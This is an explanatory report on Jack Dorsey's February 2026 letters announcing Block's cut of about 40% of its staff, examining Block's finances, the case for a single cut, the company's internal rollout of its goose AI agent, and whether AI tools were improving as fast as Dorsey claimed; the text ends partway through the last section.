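# Jack Dorsey's February 2026 letters explaining Block's AI-driven job cuts

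## What is Block, and what did it announce on 26 February 2026?

Block, Inc. is an American financial technology company. Its two main products are Square, which businesses use to take card payments, and Cash App, a phone app people use to send, spend and borrow money. On 26 February 2026 its head, Jack Dorsey, announced that he was cutting the company from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. He explained the decision in a letter to employees (the staff note) and another to investors (the shareholder letter). In both he argued that Block was doing well and that artificial intelligence now let smaller teams do more.

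Other large employers had announced tens of thousands of job cuts in the months before, and some had played down any link with AI, but Dorsey explicitly cited AI. The Associated Press article *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block* (Kurtenbach, 2026) quoted the market commentator Stephen Innes, who saw Block as a public test case in a years-long debate over whether people would lose their jobs to AI.

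### The company and its leaders

Square was Block's first business. Dorsey and James McKelvey founded the company in 2009 so that small businesses could accept cards, which many could not do, and the whole company was called Square until late 2021. Square now sells these businesses card readers, tills, and software for orders, stock and payroll, and provides them with bank accounts and loans. It earns a fee on each payment. According to Block's *Form 10-K*, the annual report that American companies file with the securities regulator, more than 4.5 million sellers (Block's word for the businesses that use Square) took $250 billion in payments through it in 2025. They trade in eight countries: the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France and Spain.

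Cash App serves consumers, nearly all of them in the United States. It began as a way to send money to other people. That service is still free in most cases, and Block treats it as advertising for the rest of the app. Block has since added a debit card, direct deposit of wages, share trading, bitcoin and Cash App Borrow, a short-term loan with a fixed fee. Block counted 59 million accounts that made at least one transaction in December 2025. The number of customers is somewhat lower because one person may hold several accounts.

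Block bought Afterpay, an Australian company, in January 2022. Afterpay lets shoppers split a purchase into instalments, typically four, two weeks apart, with no fee if they pay on time. Block pays the shop at once, minus a percentage, and bears the loss if the shopper never pays.

Block also has bitcoin businesses. Bitkey is a wallet for people who want to hold their own bitcoin without a bank or exchange. Proto makes machines for bitcoin mining, the computing work that keeps the bitcoin network running and earns new coins for whoever does it. Spiral is an independent team that writes open-source bitcoin software. Block owns most of the music streaming service TIDAL as well. But its two main products, Cash App and Square, together produced over 99% of its gross profit in 2025. About 61% came from Cash App, including Afterpay's instalment plans, and 38% from Square.

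Dorsey has run Block since its founding. Since April 2022 his title has been "Block Head", the company's version of chief executive, and he also chairs the board. He co-founded Twitter and led it twice, from 2007 to 2008 and from 2015 to 2021. Block's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document that shareholders receive before the annual meeting, lists his salary as $2.75 a year. He receives no share awards. The directors who set executive pay agreed to this at his request, reasoning that he already owns enough of the company to share its shareholders' interests.

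The other name on the shareholder letter is Amrita Ahuja. She joined Block from the video game company Blizzard Entertainment as chief financial officer in January 2019 and also became chief operating officer in February 2023. In September 2025 she took charge of personnel as People Lead. She held all three posts, under Dorsey, at the time of the cut.

### How Block measures its results

Two measures recur throughout the announcement, and neither is the revenue figure with which most companies begin.

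Block judges its growth by gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service. Revenue would be a misleading measure, mainly because of bitcoin. When a Cash App customer buys bitcoin, Block books the whole price as revenue and what it paid for the coins as a cost. In 2025 the bitcoin businesses brought in $8.50 billion of revenue, over a third of the total, but only $0.42 billion of gross profit. Customers bought less bitcoin than in 2024, so Block's revenue barely changed even though its other businesses grew.

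The second measure is adjusted operating income. Ordinary operating income is what remains of gross profit after the costs of running the company: engineers, marketing, administration, and losses on fraud and unpaid loans. Block's adjusted version then leaves out restructuring costs, some legal and other one-off charges, and the accounting charges that follow from buying other companies. Wages stay in, and so does pay in the form of shares. Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* contains the accounts from which these figures come:

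| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 24.12 | 24.19 | under 1% |
| Direct cost of providing the service | 15.23 | 13.83 | −9% |
| Gross profit | 8.89 | 10.36 | +17% |
| Operating income | 0.89 | 1.71 | +91% |
| Adjusted operating income | 1.61 | 2.08 | +30% |

Adjusted operating income excludes restructuring costs such as severance pay. The salaries Block saves by dismissing thousands of people will therefore raise the measure, and the severance it pays them won't reduce it.

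These figures support Dorsey's description of 2025 as a strong year. His statement that gross profit growth "more than doubled" during the year refers to the year-over-year growth rate, which rose from 9% in the first quarter to 24% in the fourth. Gross profit itself rose about 25% between those two quarters, from $2.29 billion to $2.87 billion.

Much of that late surge came from lending. Block groups its loans and banking services as "Financial Solutions", which supplied about two thirds of the fourth quarter's increase over the same quarter of 2024. Gross profit somewhat overstates what Block earns from loans, because it includes the fees but doesn't subtract the money that borrowers fail to repay. Block deducts those losses later in its accounts, together with losses on fraud and other payments. The combined losses roughly doubled in the fourth quarter, from $245 million to $510 million.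 Adjusted operating income, which is calculated after these losses, still rose 46% for the quarter, to $588 million.

Dorsey also told shareholders that Block had passed the "Rule of 40", a rough test of a technology company's health in which growth and profit margin should add up to at least 40. Block adds its gross profit growth to its adjusted operating income as a percentage of gross profit. The total was 44 in the fourth quarter (24 plus 20) but 37 for all of 2025, and Ahuja described a full year above 40 as still to come.

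### The day's events in order

On Thursday, 26 February, Dorsey emailed a note to Block's staff and also posted it publicly on X (formerly Twitter). It was all in lower case and signed "jack". Neither of his two letters gives a time, but their wording shows that the staff note came first. In it, he promised that every employee would learn that day whether they were being asked to leave, entering consultation, or being asked to stay.

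The shareholder letter, which was also Block's quarterly report, followed. It opens by referring to the news of the job cuts, which Dorsey had already given his team. Dorsey wrote the opening pages, and the rest covers the year's results and the forecast for 2026. That later part mentions the cuts again and refers to Block as an early builder of "agentic AI tools".

A language model is an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to produce text and computer code. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model and other software to carry out a task in several steps. For example, an agent asked to fix a fault in an app can search the company's code for the cause, write a correction, run the tests, and try again if they fail. A simple chatbot would only describe the fix and leave the rest to the engineer. Dorsey uses a broader term, "intelligence tools", to mean AI systems that write code,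 answer questions and carry out tasks.

Block had scheduled a call with financial analysts for 2 p.m. Pacific time. In the prepared remarks for Block's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Earnings Call*, Dorsey referred listeners to the email he had posted and then repeated the argument of the shareholder letter, much of it word for word. Ahuja then presented the results and forecast gross profit of $12.20 billion for 2026, up 18%, and adjusted operating income of $3.20 billion, up 54%. She said the forecast took the smaller staff into account. Owen Jennings, who leads the business side, and Nick Molnar, who leads sales and marketing, joined them for questions.

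At 3:35 p.m., about 50 minutes after the call was due to end, Dorsey was to host a live video session to thank employees. Those leaving could use the company's email and Slack chat until that evening so they could say goodbye. He told those staying to expect another note from him the next day.

### How many jobs, and what "consultation" means

Reports describe the cut, from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000, in different ways. Kurtenbach's headline uses 40%, while Fox Business' *Jack Dorsey cuts nearly half of Block workforce amid major AI overhaul* uses Dorsey's phrase from both letters. The shareholder letter has "nearly half" on its first page and "over 40%" in the section on the forecast.

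"Over 40%" describes the cut more exactly. Block had 10,205 full-time employees on 31 December 2025, not counting temporary staff and consultants. Reducing that number to just under 6,000 meant cutting a little over 4,200 jobs, or about 41%. Halving the workforce would have meant cutting about 900 more.

Dorsey's figure of "over 4,000" covers both the people he was asking to leave and those "entering into consultation", a step required by employment law in many countries outside the United States. An American employer can generally end a job without discussing the decision first, subject mainly to rules on notice. In many other countries, an employer planning a large cut must present it as a proposal, explain the reasons to the affected staff or their representatives, and hear alternatives, such as moving people to other posts, before dismissing anyone. In Britain this applies to an employer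 that plans 20 or more redundancies at one workplace within 90 days, and for 100 or more the talks must begin at least 45 days before the first dismissal. An employee who entered consultation on 26 February therefore still had a job, but Block proposed to abolish it. Dorsey also warned in the staff note that severance terms abroad would vary with local requirements.

Nobody outside the company could tell how large this group was. About a quarter of Block's full-time employees, 2,472 people, worked outside the United States, so an evenly spread cut would have eliminated roughly 1,000 jobs abroad. Block published no breakdown by location that day, and Kurtenbach reported the next morning that it was unclear which employees would lose their jobs in which locations.

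The same day, Block estimated the cost of the cuts in its *Form 8-K* (2026), the notice an American company files with the securities regulator to report a major event. It estimated charges of $450 million to $500 million, or somewhat over $100,000 for each job. Most of this was cash for notice periods, severance and benefits, and the rest was for shares that departing staff would still receive. Block expected to record most of the charge by the end of March and to substantially complete the cuts by the end of June.

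## What did Dorsey tell staff and shareholders?

Dorsey wrote roughly 600 words to his employees and about as many to his investors. The two letters are easy to confuse because in both he claimed that intelligence tools change "what it means to build and run a company". Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) traced the announcement to the shareholder letter, while eWeek's *More Tech Layoffs* (2026) quoted the staff note. Dorsey gave the severance terms, argued for cutting once and admitted possible mistakes only in the staff note, while his prediction that most companies would soon do the same appears only in the shareholder letter.

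Dorsey did not use the term "AI" in either text. Block did use it in the later pages of the shareholder letter, where it wrote of small teams "using AI to automate more work".

### The staff note

Dorsey, posting as @jack, followed a paragraph on the size of the cut with a list of what departing employees would receive, because he wanted them to know it "before anything else". In the United States they would get:

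- their salary for 20 weeks, plus one week for each year they had worked at Block
- the shares due to them up to the end of May
- six months of health care
- the devices Block had issued to them
- $5,000 to spend on whatever would help them move on

Someone with five years at the company would therefore receive 25 weeks' pay. Block pays its staff partly in stock, which they receive in instalments. These normally stop as soon as someone leaves a company, but Dorsey let them continue for another three months. Many Americans get their health insurance through their employer, so losing a job can mean losing cover.

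Companies often announce job cuts without giving figures for exit pay. *Layoff Announcements* (2026), by the public relations trade site Everything-PR, examined 50 company messages about job cuts and found that 48 gave a number for the cuts but only 25 gave figures for exit pay.

Dorsey then denied that Block was "in trouble". He wrote that gross profit was growing, the company was serving more customers and profitability was improving. He gave no figures, but Block's financial statements support his claims about profit, and the number of Cash App accounts active each month rose from 57 million to 59 million during 2025.

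Dorsey then explained that the tools, "paired with smaller and flatter teams", were making a new way of working possible. A flat team has few layers of management between the people doing the work and the head of the company. He was therefore giving two causes, AI and a simpler organisation, and Block could have had some of the benefit of the second without AI. In the shareholder letter, he credited the tools alone with the change.

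Dorsey described two options, cutting gradually as the change played out or cutting at once. He chose the second, arguing that repeated rounds damage morale, focus, and the trust of customers and shareholders, though he didn't mention the trust of employees. He added that a smaller company could grow on its own terms "instead of constantly reacting to market pressures".

He also admitted that the company might have chosen wrongly in some cases. Block had carried out "a full review" of the roles it needed, he wrote, and had "built in flexibility" to deal with errors. He explained neither phrase. He said more that spring on a podcast from Sequoia Capital, an investment firm whose partner Roelof Botha sits on Block's board. According to Burleigh (2026), in *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process*, Block's leaders had asked themselves for the smallest number of people who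 could:

- keep the service fully running
- satisfy the company's regulators
- deliver the growth Block had promised Wall Street while rebuilding the company around AI

They settled on a cut of about 40%, which left some spare staff in case they had made mistakes, and Dorsey added, "Which we did." By his account, they went from exploring the idea to carrying it out within three weeks. Investors' expectations had helped to set the size of the new company, although Dorsey had told staff that a smaller Block would be freer from market pressure.

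At the end of the note, Dorsey thanked the employees who were leaving, apologised to them, and said the decision did not reflect on their work. To those staying he wrote, "i made this decision, and i'll own it", and asked them to help rebuild the company with "intelligence at the core of everything we do".

### The shareholder letter

Dorsey ordered his part of the shareholder letter differently. He gave the size of the cut in the first paragraph and spent the next two on Block's success: faster gross profit growth, more lending, more payments through Square, and larger share buybacks. Then he asked why a company doing this well would change how it operates.

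Dorsey told shareholders that "the core thesis" was that intelligence tools had changed how to build and run a company, and that a much smaller team using Block's tools "can do more and do it better". He wrote that the tools' capabilities "are compounding faster every week". In the staff note, he had written more loosely that the change was "accelerating rapidly".

In the letter, Dorsey also said he thought most other companies were late in seeing the change. He predicted that within a year, by late February 2027, the majority would reach the same conclusion and "make similar structural changes". He didn't define "similar", so people could disagree about whether the prediction had come true. The word might include removing a layer of managers, or only cuts on the scale of Block's.

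Dorsey also told investors that the cut was about more than efficiency. He argued that the shops and consumers who use Block would feel the same economic change, and that Block would have to help them through it quickly. He said he wanted to build a company with AI at its centre, a short list of priorities and faster decisions.

Twelve pages later, the section on Block's forecast gives a second, more conventional explanation. Block wrote that it was acting "decisively now" instead of "tentatively over the coming months and years", and that it expected the change to improve its "operating leverage", which means profit growing faster than sales because costs rise more slowly. Block expected the smaller staff to start raising adjusted operating income noticeably in the second quarter, with the full effect in the second half of the year.

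Dorsey told analysts in prepared remarks that the tools were improving faster "every single week". He added that Block already knew how to grow, so the cut was "a choice about how we operate".

### The argument step by step

Neither text contains the whole argument. Put together, they give this:

1. Intelligence tools have changed what a company needs, so that a much smaller team can do the same work or more.
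2. Block already sees this happening inside the company.
3. The tools are getting better at an increasing rate.
4. Block will therefore have to become much smaller sooner or later.
5. One deep cut does less harm to morale, focus and trust than a series of smaller ones.

Conclusion: Block should make the whole cut now.

The letters contain good evidence that Block was growing and profitable, which counters the suspicion that it was cutting jobs to survive. But that evidence doesn't establish any of the five premises. Block earned its 2025 results with more than 10,000 people, so those results can't show what 6,000 people would achieve. Dorsey wrote that the results were "just beginning to reflect" faster product development.

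In the letters, Dorsey gave no evidence for his claim that Block was already seeing the change. He didn't describe a team that had shrunk, adopted the tools and kept up its output, which would have been the most direct evidence. Ahuja gave analysts a figure for engineers' productivity on the call, but neither letter includes it. According to Burleigh, Dorsey also wrote the board a detailed note about the decision, which may include any measurements he had.

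Dorsey's claim that the tools' capabilities were compounding faster every week is stronger than it may look. Something compounds when each gain builds on the last, as interest does in a savings account, and compounding faster means that the rate of growth is rising too. To support this, Dorsey would have needed repeated measurements of what the tools could do, but he gave none and named no tools. On the podcast, he drew on personal experience, saying that he and other leaders had tried new models from the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI around the end-of-year holidays and found them much more powerful than before.

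Even if all of this is true, Block didn't necessarily have to shrink. If the tools let each person do 70% more work, 6,000 people could do what about 10,200 did before, but 10,200 people with the same tools could do 70% more. Which is better depends on how much useful work remains. Block's gross profit was growing at 24% a year, and in the same letter the company listed several new products and markets it planned to invest in. Dorsey didn't explain why Block couldn't use the extra capacity.

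He hinted at two answers. He told shareholders that a company of the new size "has no excuse for being slow", which suggests he saw smallness as an advantage in itself. This is plausible, because large groups spend a lot of time coordinating, but it would have been just as true before AI. He also promised "extreme focus" on four things. If Block was going to stop doing some of its work, it could manage with fewer people even if the tools raised output by much less than 70%.

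### Is one large cut better than several?

Dorsey's argument for a single cut is the most developed part of the staff note, and it is somewhat persuasive. People who survive one round of layoffs have reason to expect another. Some start looking for other jobs, and those with the best prospects can leave most easily. Others avoid long projects they may not be there to finish. If employees believe a cut is the last one, they should worry much less.

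Research on repeated layoffs supports part of this reasoning. In *Repeated Downsizing Contact* (2004), Sarah Moore, Leon Grunberg and Edward Greenberg studied employees of a large manufacturer that had been through several waves of cuts, to see whether people become hardened to layoffs or more vulnerable to them. Employees with more exposure felt less secure in their jobs, were more likely to want to quit, and reported more depression and health problems, which suggests that people don't simply get used to layoffs.

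But the study compared workers by how often they had encountered layoffs, so it didn't compare one cut of 40% with four cuts of 10%, which is closer to the choice Dorsey described. A single cut can also drive away people the company wants to keep. In *Keeping Your Headcount When All About You Are Losing Theirs* (2008), Charlie Trevor and Anthony Nyberg found that companies that laid people off later had more resignations, even when the layoffs were small.

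On the podcast, Dorsey also defended acting early by saying he didn't want to make the cut "with our backs against a wall", because a company that acts sooner can treat people with more "integrity" and "generosity". A business that is running out of money can't easily offer 20 weeks' pay. If the jobs have to go, this is a good reason to cut them while profits are high, but a weaker reason to cut them all on one day, since a profitable company could offer the same terms over several rounds.

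The case for one cut also depends on knowing the right final size. If Block was certain it needed just under 6,000 people, cutting in stages would only have prolonged the process. If it was unsure, smaller cuts would have let it see how well the tools replaced the first people to leave before dismissing more. At Block's estimated cost per job cut, dismissing 1,000 people too many would waste more than $100 million, before any recruitment costs. If Block cut too few, it would pay salaries for people it didn't need, but it could correct that later. Dorsey kept some spare staff in case of mistakes, which reduces the risk of cutting too many but doesn't remove it.

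Dorsey also did not consider shrinking Block by leaving positions unfilled when people left, which is slow but involves no dismissals. Fortune (2024) reported that he had strictly capped hiring and headcount, so Block already had some of the means to do this.

Block had already been cutting jobs in stages for two years, and was still doing so that month, which is a more awkward objection. On 7 February, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026), in *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push*, reported that the company was warning hundreds of employees that they might lose their jobs in annual performance reviews, with up to 10% of the workforce at risk. *Jack Dorsey's Block looking to cut up to 10% of workforce*, from The Block, an unrelated news site, described this as the third significant reduction in roughly two years, after about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025.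 It said the reviews were expected to run until late February. The cut of 26 February was therefore at least the fourth.

The effect on staff was consistent with Dorsey's argument. A week before the announcement, WIRED's *Inside the Rolling Layoffs at Jack Dorsey's Block* described widespread anxiety among remaining staff after hundreds of dismissals in early February. One employee had complained to Dorsey at a company-wide meeting that morale was "probably the worst I've felt in four years".

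Dorsey could reply that dismissing people for poor performance is different from eliminating their jobs. He seems to have had this distinction in mind when he told departing staff that the decision didn't reflect on their work. He could also say that he wanted to stop repeated rounds of cuts because Block had been through them. But he didn't mention the earlier rounds in the note, so employees had to reconcile them with his argument themselves. The timing makes this harder, because by his later account Block's leaders agreed after the holidays that the company would not stay the same size, and the February performance dismissals came after that.

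The single cut didn't end the layoffs either. *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, a summary of Business Insider's reporting by the entertainment site Baller Alert, describes a new round on 4 November 2026. Block didn't disclose its size. American employees could get at least seven weeks' severance plus a week per year of service and, if they signed an agreement, 90 days' pay without having to work. If they could receive both the severance and the 90 days' pay, the total is close to February's 20 weeks, but the company covered health premiums for three months instead of six. Employees who kept their jobs in February got less certainty than the staff note had led them to expect, though the November round may have been far smaller and doesn't show that gradual cuts would have worked better.

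### What each audience learned

Both texts were public, so an employee could read the shareholder letter and an investor could read the staff note. Still, Dorsey chose what to put in front of each group:

| Subject | Staff note | Dorsey's pages of the shareholder letter |
|---|---|---|
| Severance | Full terms for American staff | Nothing |
| Results for 2025 | Brief, without figures | Two paragraphs |
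| One cut or several | A full argument | One sentence on acting before being forced to |
| Possible mistakes | An admission | Nothing |
| Other companies | Nothing | Most will make similar changes within a year |
| Earlier rounds of layoffs | Nothing | Nothing |
| Over-hiring | Nothing | Nothing |

If Dorsey's prediction about other companies was right, more than 4,000 people were about to look for work just as most employers prepared to reorganise in the same way. In the staff note, he told them only that they would be great contributors "to any organization". The note also does not mention that Block expected its profit to rise in 2026, partly because of lower costs.

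Dorsey admitted to staff that some choices might be wrong, but his letter to investors contains no similar admission. The legal notice at the back does list the workforce reduction and greater reliance on AI, along with tariffs, competition and many other factors, as things that could make results differ from the forecast.

Dorsey did not tell staff or shareholders which teams would shrink most, how Block had arrived at its target, or that it had hired too many people in the past. He admitted the overhiring in a reply on X, which eWeek reported the next day.

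Block gave the securities regulator another explanation in its Form 8-K, where a company reporting a restructuring must describe the circumstances that led to it. Block wrote that the plan would "better align our organizational structure with our operating model and strategic priorities". The form doesn't cite AI as a reason for the plan and mentions it only among the risks, where Block warns that the expected benefits of AI tools might not materialise. Block attached the shareholder letter to the same filing, but under a provision that exempts it from some of the legal liability that applies to filed statements. Companies routinely treat their results this way, and such forms are often vague, so the wording isn't evidence that Block doubted Dorsey's explanation.

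Block doesn't appear to have published the follow-up note that Dorsey had promised the remaining employees, though he may have sent it privately. In a 5 March update to *Bitcoin advocate Jack Dorsey wants to slash 50% of Block’s workforce*, Wright (2026) reported that Block's managers had been speaking at investor conferences, but that the company had released no details of how it would carry out the plan beyond those in its filings and the original staff note.

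## How had Block pushed its employees to use AI before the cut?

Block's employees were using its main AI tool, an agent called goose, long before Dorsey praised the company's tools to investors. Block had been developing goose since 2023, and over the next three years the company went from inviting staff to try AI to requiring them to use it.

### How goose began

Goose started as the side project of Bradley Axen, an engineer who wanted a program to do the chores that surround programming, such as setting up the software an engineer needs before starting work. In early 2023, language models could only produce text. In the middle of that year they gained "function calling", the ability to reply with a structured request for another program to run a particular piece of software. This made an agent practical, but someone still had to write a separate connection for every system that goose used.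 Angie Jones, the Block vice-president in charge of AI tools, wrote in her slides for a talk, *The Accidental Revolution*, that goose was still hard to scale in late 2023 (Jones, 2025).

Block's management came to AI separately, through a long email to Dorsey from Dhanji Prasanna, an engineer who had worked at the company on and off since 2011. Prasanna described the email in Sequoia Capital's *Block CTO Dhanji Prasanna*, a podcast of 30 September 2025. He had written that Block was "well behind the eight ball" and should hire a chief technology officer, someone other than himself, to change that. Dorsey flew to Sydney, discussed it with him for two days and gave him the job. Prasanna then reviewed the experiments engineers already had under way, found goose among seven or eight others, and gave Axen a team of six or seven people.

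In late 2024 the team rebuilt goose around the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI agents to other software. Anthropic had been working on the protocol, and Block was an early contributor.

Block released goose as open-source software on 28 January 2025, so anyone could use and change its code for free. Block's announcement (2025) presented goose mainly as a tool to spare software engineers maintenance and repetitive work. Fortune (2025) reported the same day that goose could do jobs ranging from checking code for bugs to sending emails. Prasanna argued that giving the program away made practical sense because Block had about 3,000 engineers to improve it, while the open-source community could supply ten times as many.

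### How goose works

Goose has no language model of its own. The user connects it to one made by another company, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-5. Prasanna compared the model to a brain in a jar, which can only chat, and goose to the arms and legs that let it act. Goose's technical documentation describes a loop:

1. The user types a request.
2. Goose sends the request to the model, with a list of the tools it can use. One tool might search the documents in Google Drive, for example.
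3. The model replies with a "tool call", which names a tool and gives the details needed to run it. The model can't run anything itself.
4. Goose runs the tool and sends the result back to the model.
5. The model uses the result to choose the next tool call. When it needs no more tools, it writes its answer to the user.

If a tool fails, goose sends the error message back to the model, which can then try something else. This is the main practical difference from an ordinary script, which follows fixed steps and usually stops when one fails.

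In Prasanna's example, an employee asks goose for a third-quarter marketing report. Goose passes the request to the model, which replies with a query for Snowflake, one of Block's data systems. Goose runs the query and returns the figures. The model then writes a short program to chart them, and goose runs that too. If the program crashes, the model gets the error and rewrites the code. Finally, the model drafts the text and has goose save the report as a PDF or Google Doc, which goose can also email to whoever needs it.

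The employee has typed one sentence, but someone still has to check the report, because the model might pick the wrong set of figures or define a sale differently from the finance department. The resulting charts would look as convincing as correct ones.

How much goose can do without approval depends on its settings. On its open-source blog, Block (2025) promised that goose "always asks for confirmation before making changes". By September, Prasanna was describing confirmation as one of several modes. Cautious users could approve each risky step, while others let goose run on its own. In either case, goose had the same access rights as the employee using it, so a salesperson's copy couldn't open files that the salesperson wasn't allowed to open.

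Each turn of the loop also uses tokens, the short words or parts of words in which language models read and write text. Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token. The user's request, the list of tools, any files and all the results use tokens. Employees at Block tended to switch on every connection in case they needed it, and goose then sent a description of every tool to the model each time. Those descriptions took up much of the text that a model can handle at once. Jones explained on HangarDX, a podcast about software teams, that Block solved this by having the model first work out which connections a request needed.

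### From the engineers to everyone else

The public release also made goose popular inside Block. It trended on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and Jones recalled that employees in marketing, finance, customer service and other departments saw the news and asked for an agent too. Most of them could not easily use goose, which was made for engineers. They had to install it by typing commands and log it in to each system separately, and it had no connection to many of the programs they used.

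Block removed these obstacles one at a time. It installed goose on employees' computers with the connections already set up. The security team was alarmed that people were downloading connections written by strangers, so Block's engineers wrote more than 60 of their own during a week set aside for experiments. Jones's staff, who had been teaching outside programmers to use goose, began to run weekly classes for colleagues who had never written code. Block also opened two Slack channels, one for help and one for showing off results. Jones gave the example of a salesman who posted that he had processed 80,000 sales leads in a couple of minutes instead of a week. His colleagues then wanted to learn how. According to the podcast's notes, Aviator's *How Block Deployed AI Agents Company-Wide in 2 Months* (2025), goose spread to every department in eight weeks.

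Block was publishing figures on its employees' AI use by April 2025, when *MCP in the Enterprise* (Jones, 2025) reported that thousands of them used goose every day. Prasanna gave more figures in September, and Jones's slides followed in October.

| Date | Use of goose | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Thousands of employees daily | 50–75% on common tasks, according to most employees |
| September 2025 | The majority of the company | 8–10 hours a week, according to engineers |
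| October 2025 | Doubled in one month (period not given) | 8–10 hours or more a week for 75% of engineers |

These figures measure different things. Someone who saves 75% of the time on a task that takes an hour a week saves 45 minutes, whereas ten hours is a quarter of a normal working week. The April and September figures also come from employees' own reports.

Claims about the number of users also grew as others repeated them. All Things Open, which organised a conference where Jones spoke, wrote that 12,000 Block employees were using AI agents in 15 kinds of job. That is more people than Block employed full-time at the end of 2025, and Prasanna had claimed only a majority. The figure probably includes everyone with access to the tools, even those who rarely opened them.

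### From encouragement to obligation

For most of 2025, Block's stated policy was to persuade employees to use AI. Jones thought it was too early to bet on any one product, so Block offered employees what she called a "toy box" of AI tools and let each team choose its favourite. Its Android engineers, for instance, preferred Firebender. Jones told HangarDX that engineers resist tools that are forced on them but will try them if they have a choice. The lessons on her October slides included "AI as freedom, not fear" and "Community > compliance".

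The same slides describe a planned move "from enablement to full adoption", in which Block would first make AI use more consistent and then seek measurable gains in productivity. According to the slides, Block expected its engineering teams to train their members, share what they learned and make their repositories "AI-native". A repository stores a product's code, and making it AI-native means arranging it so that agents can work on it, review changes and run checks automatically. Block turned this work into a game called Repo Quest, with levels for teams to complete.

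Jones also recruited 50 engineers as "champions". Together they maintained repositories holding about 60% of Block's code, and they spent roughly 30% of their time on AI. One team tried assigning tasks to goose directly from its work list, as a manager would to a person, and reported finishing much faster. In December 2025, Jones said Block would extend this to the whole company in 2026.

Prasanna said Block tracked a weekly figure for "manual hours saved" by goose, which he expected to reach about 25% by the end of 2025. He said the measure was complicated and combined several kinds of evidence, but he didn't explain how. Block also tracked how much of each team's code AI had written. The most enthusiastic users of goose produced 30 to 40% of their code with it when they worked on Block's older systems, while the team that built goose used it to write nearly all of its code.

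By February 2026, Block required its employees to use AI, WIRED reported on 19 February, based on interviews with employees it did not name. *Jack Dorsey’s New Company Falling Apart*, an article by Tangermann for the technology site Futurism, summarised their complaints. One employee told WIRED that it was "crazy" for management to order staff to use language models, because everyone would choose to use a good tool anyway.

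Employees also had to email Dorsey an update on their work each week, and he reportedly had AI summarise the messages. Such summaries let the head of a company hear from people several levels below him without going through their managers, which fits Dorsey's later plan for fewer layers of management. But employees don't know whether he will see any of what they write, or whether the summary will omit the part that mattered.

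The new demands coincided with February's performance dismissals. Dorsey acknowledged at a company-wide meeting that staff had "performance anxiety" and "widespread concerns about layoffs", but he also accused those who had lost their jobs of "phoning it in". Arnaud Weber, who led engineering, also attributed the dismissals to performance. Employees who heard this had good reason to be seen using AI, whether or not it helped them.

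That makes any count of AI use less informative. Heavy use suggests that a tool is helpful when employees are free to choose it, but may only show that they are complying when they have to use it. Token counts are also a weak measure because an agent that keeps failing and retrying can use more tokens than one that succeeds on the first attempt.

### Why management pushed, and what employees feared

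Roelof Botha, the Block director from Sequoia, asked Prasanna whether AI might let newcomers replace Block. Prasanna replied that it was a threat only "if we're asleep at the wheel". He wanted AI to take over the drudgery around people's real work, and he thought companies that dismissed AI as hype had not learned to make use of it.

Some tools become worth the effort only after weeks of practice, and people with deadlines may never find those weeks. This is the best answer to the employee who said that people would use a good tool without orders. Jones agreed that new users had trouble getting started. She thought the other departments took up AI because engineers had become so fast with it that everyone who worked with them had to use it to keep up. If she was right, staff were under pressure to use AI before any formal rule required it.

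But goose had spread to most of the company while Jones was still recommending choice, which supports the employee's side. In late 2025, however, employees were still not using AI as deeply as management wanted. Prasanna no longer wrote much code by hand, and preferred to describe what he wanted and let an agent produce it. He said many of Block's engineers were still moving to this way of working because agents handled small new programs such as dashboards well, but struggled with old systems containing millions of lines of code and with Block's private software, which had rarely appeared in the models' training data. An engineer who maintained one of those systems could have found a general order to use AI frustrating for practical reasons.

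Prasanna had also changed Block's structure. The company had merged its separate divisions for Square, Cash App and TIDAL into a functional organisation, in which all engineers belong to one group, partly so that it could introduce AI everywhere under the same rules. The notes to another interview with him, *How Block is becoming the most AI-native enterprise in the world* (Lenny's Newsletter, October 2025), refer to a "boring organizational change" that raised productivity even more than the AI tools did. They don't name the change, but it was probably this one. If Prasanna was right, some of the improvement that Dorsey credited to intelligence tools in the shareholder letter came from the reorganisation.

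Some employees feared they were training their own replacements, and the way Block used goose made that fear reasonable. Block encouraged anyone who got goose to do a task well to save the steps as a "recipe" and share it with colleagues. It later let staff share agents that ran on their own and had reports ready in the morning. If only one person knew how to put together a particular report, they could turn that knowledge into a recipe the whole team could run, and the recipe would stay at Block if they left.

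The fear was less well founded if it meant that employees were teaching the underlying language models. Block's contracts with the model makers included protections for its data, and a recipe only gives instructions to an existing model. A recipe also covers one task, while most jobs contain many. In March, a former product employee who had lost his job in the cut told the Guardian that "an employee is more than a series of tasks." The newspaper called him Mark, and he was one of several current and former workers who spoke to it anonymously. HCAMag's *Inside Block's major lay-off* repeated his remark.

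Block had always publicly described its AI tools as a way to help its employees. When it released goose, Prasanna said such tools could "give people time back to be their most creative selves", and one of Jones's slides read "Less toil, more creation". Amrita Ahuja took a similar line after the cut, telling Fortune (2026) that it was about "empowering our teams" with powerful tools and that she didn't think it was about "bloat". That could be true for the employees who stayed. Those who learned to use goose in 2025 had heard a lot about the hours it would save them, but Block had not mentioned in its public accounts of the programme that it might then need fewer employees.

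In December 2025, Jones said companies were hiring junior engineers again because AI made them so productive, and that Block would soon start a fellowship for them. Eleven weeks later, Dorsey announced the cut. Skill with AI did not guarantee anyone a place in the smaller company. Two days after the announcement, Fortune (2026) reported on a woman who had joined Block to build AI and lost her job within weeks.

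## Were AI tools improving as fast as Dorsey said?

AI tools were improving very quickly when Dorsey wrote his letters, and outside tests suggest that the pace had picked up in 2024. The tests don't support his stronger claim to shareholders that the tools' capabilities "are compounding faster every week". They suggest one clear acceleration, almost two years before the letter, and no public test can detect a change of pace from one week to the next.

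### Steady and faster compounding

Something compounds steadily when every doubling takes the same time. It compounds faster when each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose two AI agents can each do jobs that take a person one hour. The steady agent's limit doubles every four months. The accelerating agent's limit doubles after four months, again after two more, and again after one more:

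| Months from now | Steady agent | Accelerating agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 4 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 6 | 2.8 hours | 4 hours |
| 7 | 3.4 hours | 8 hours |

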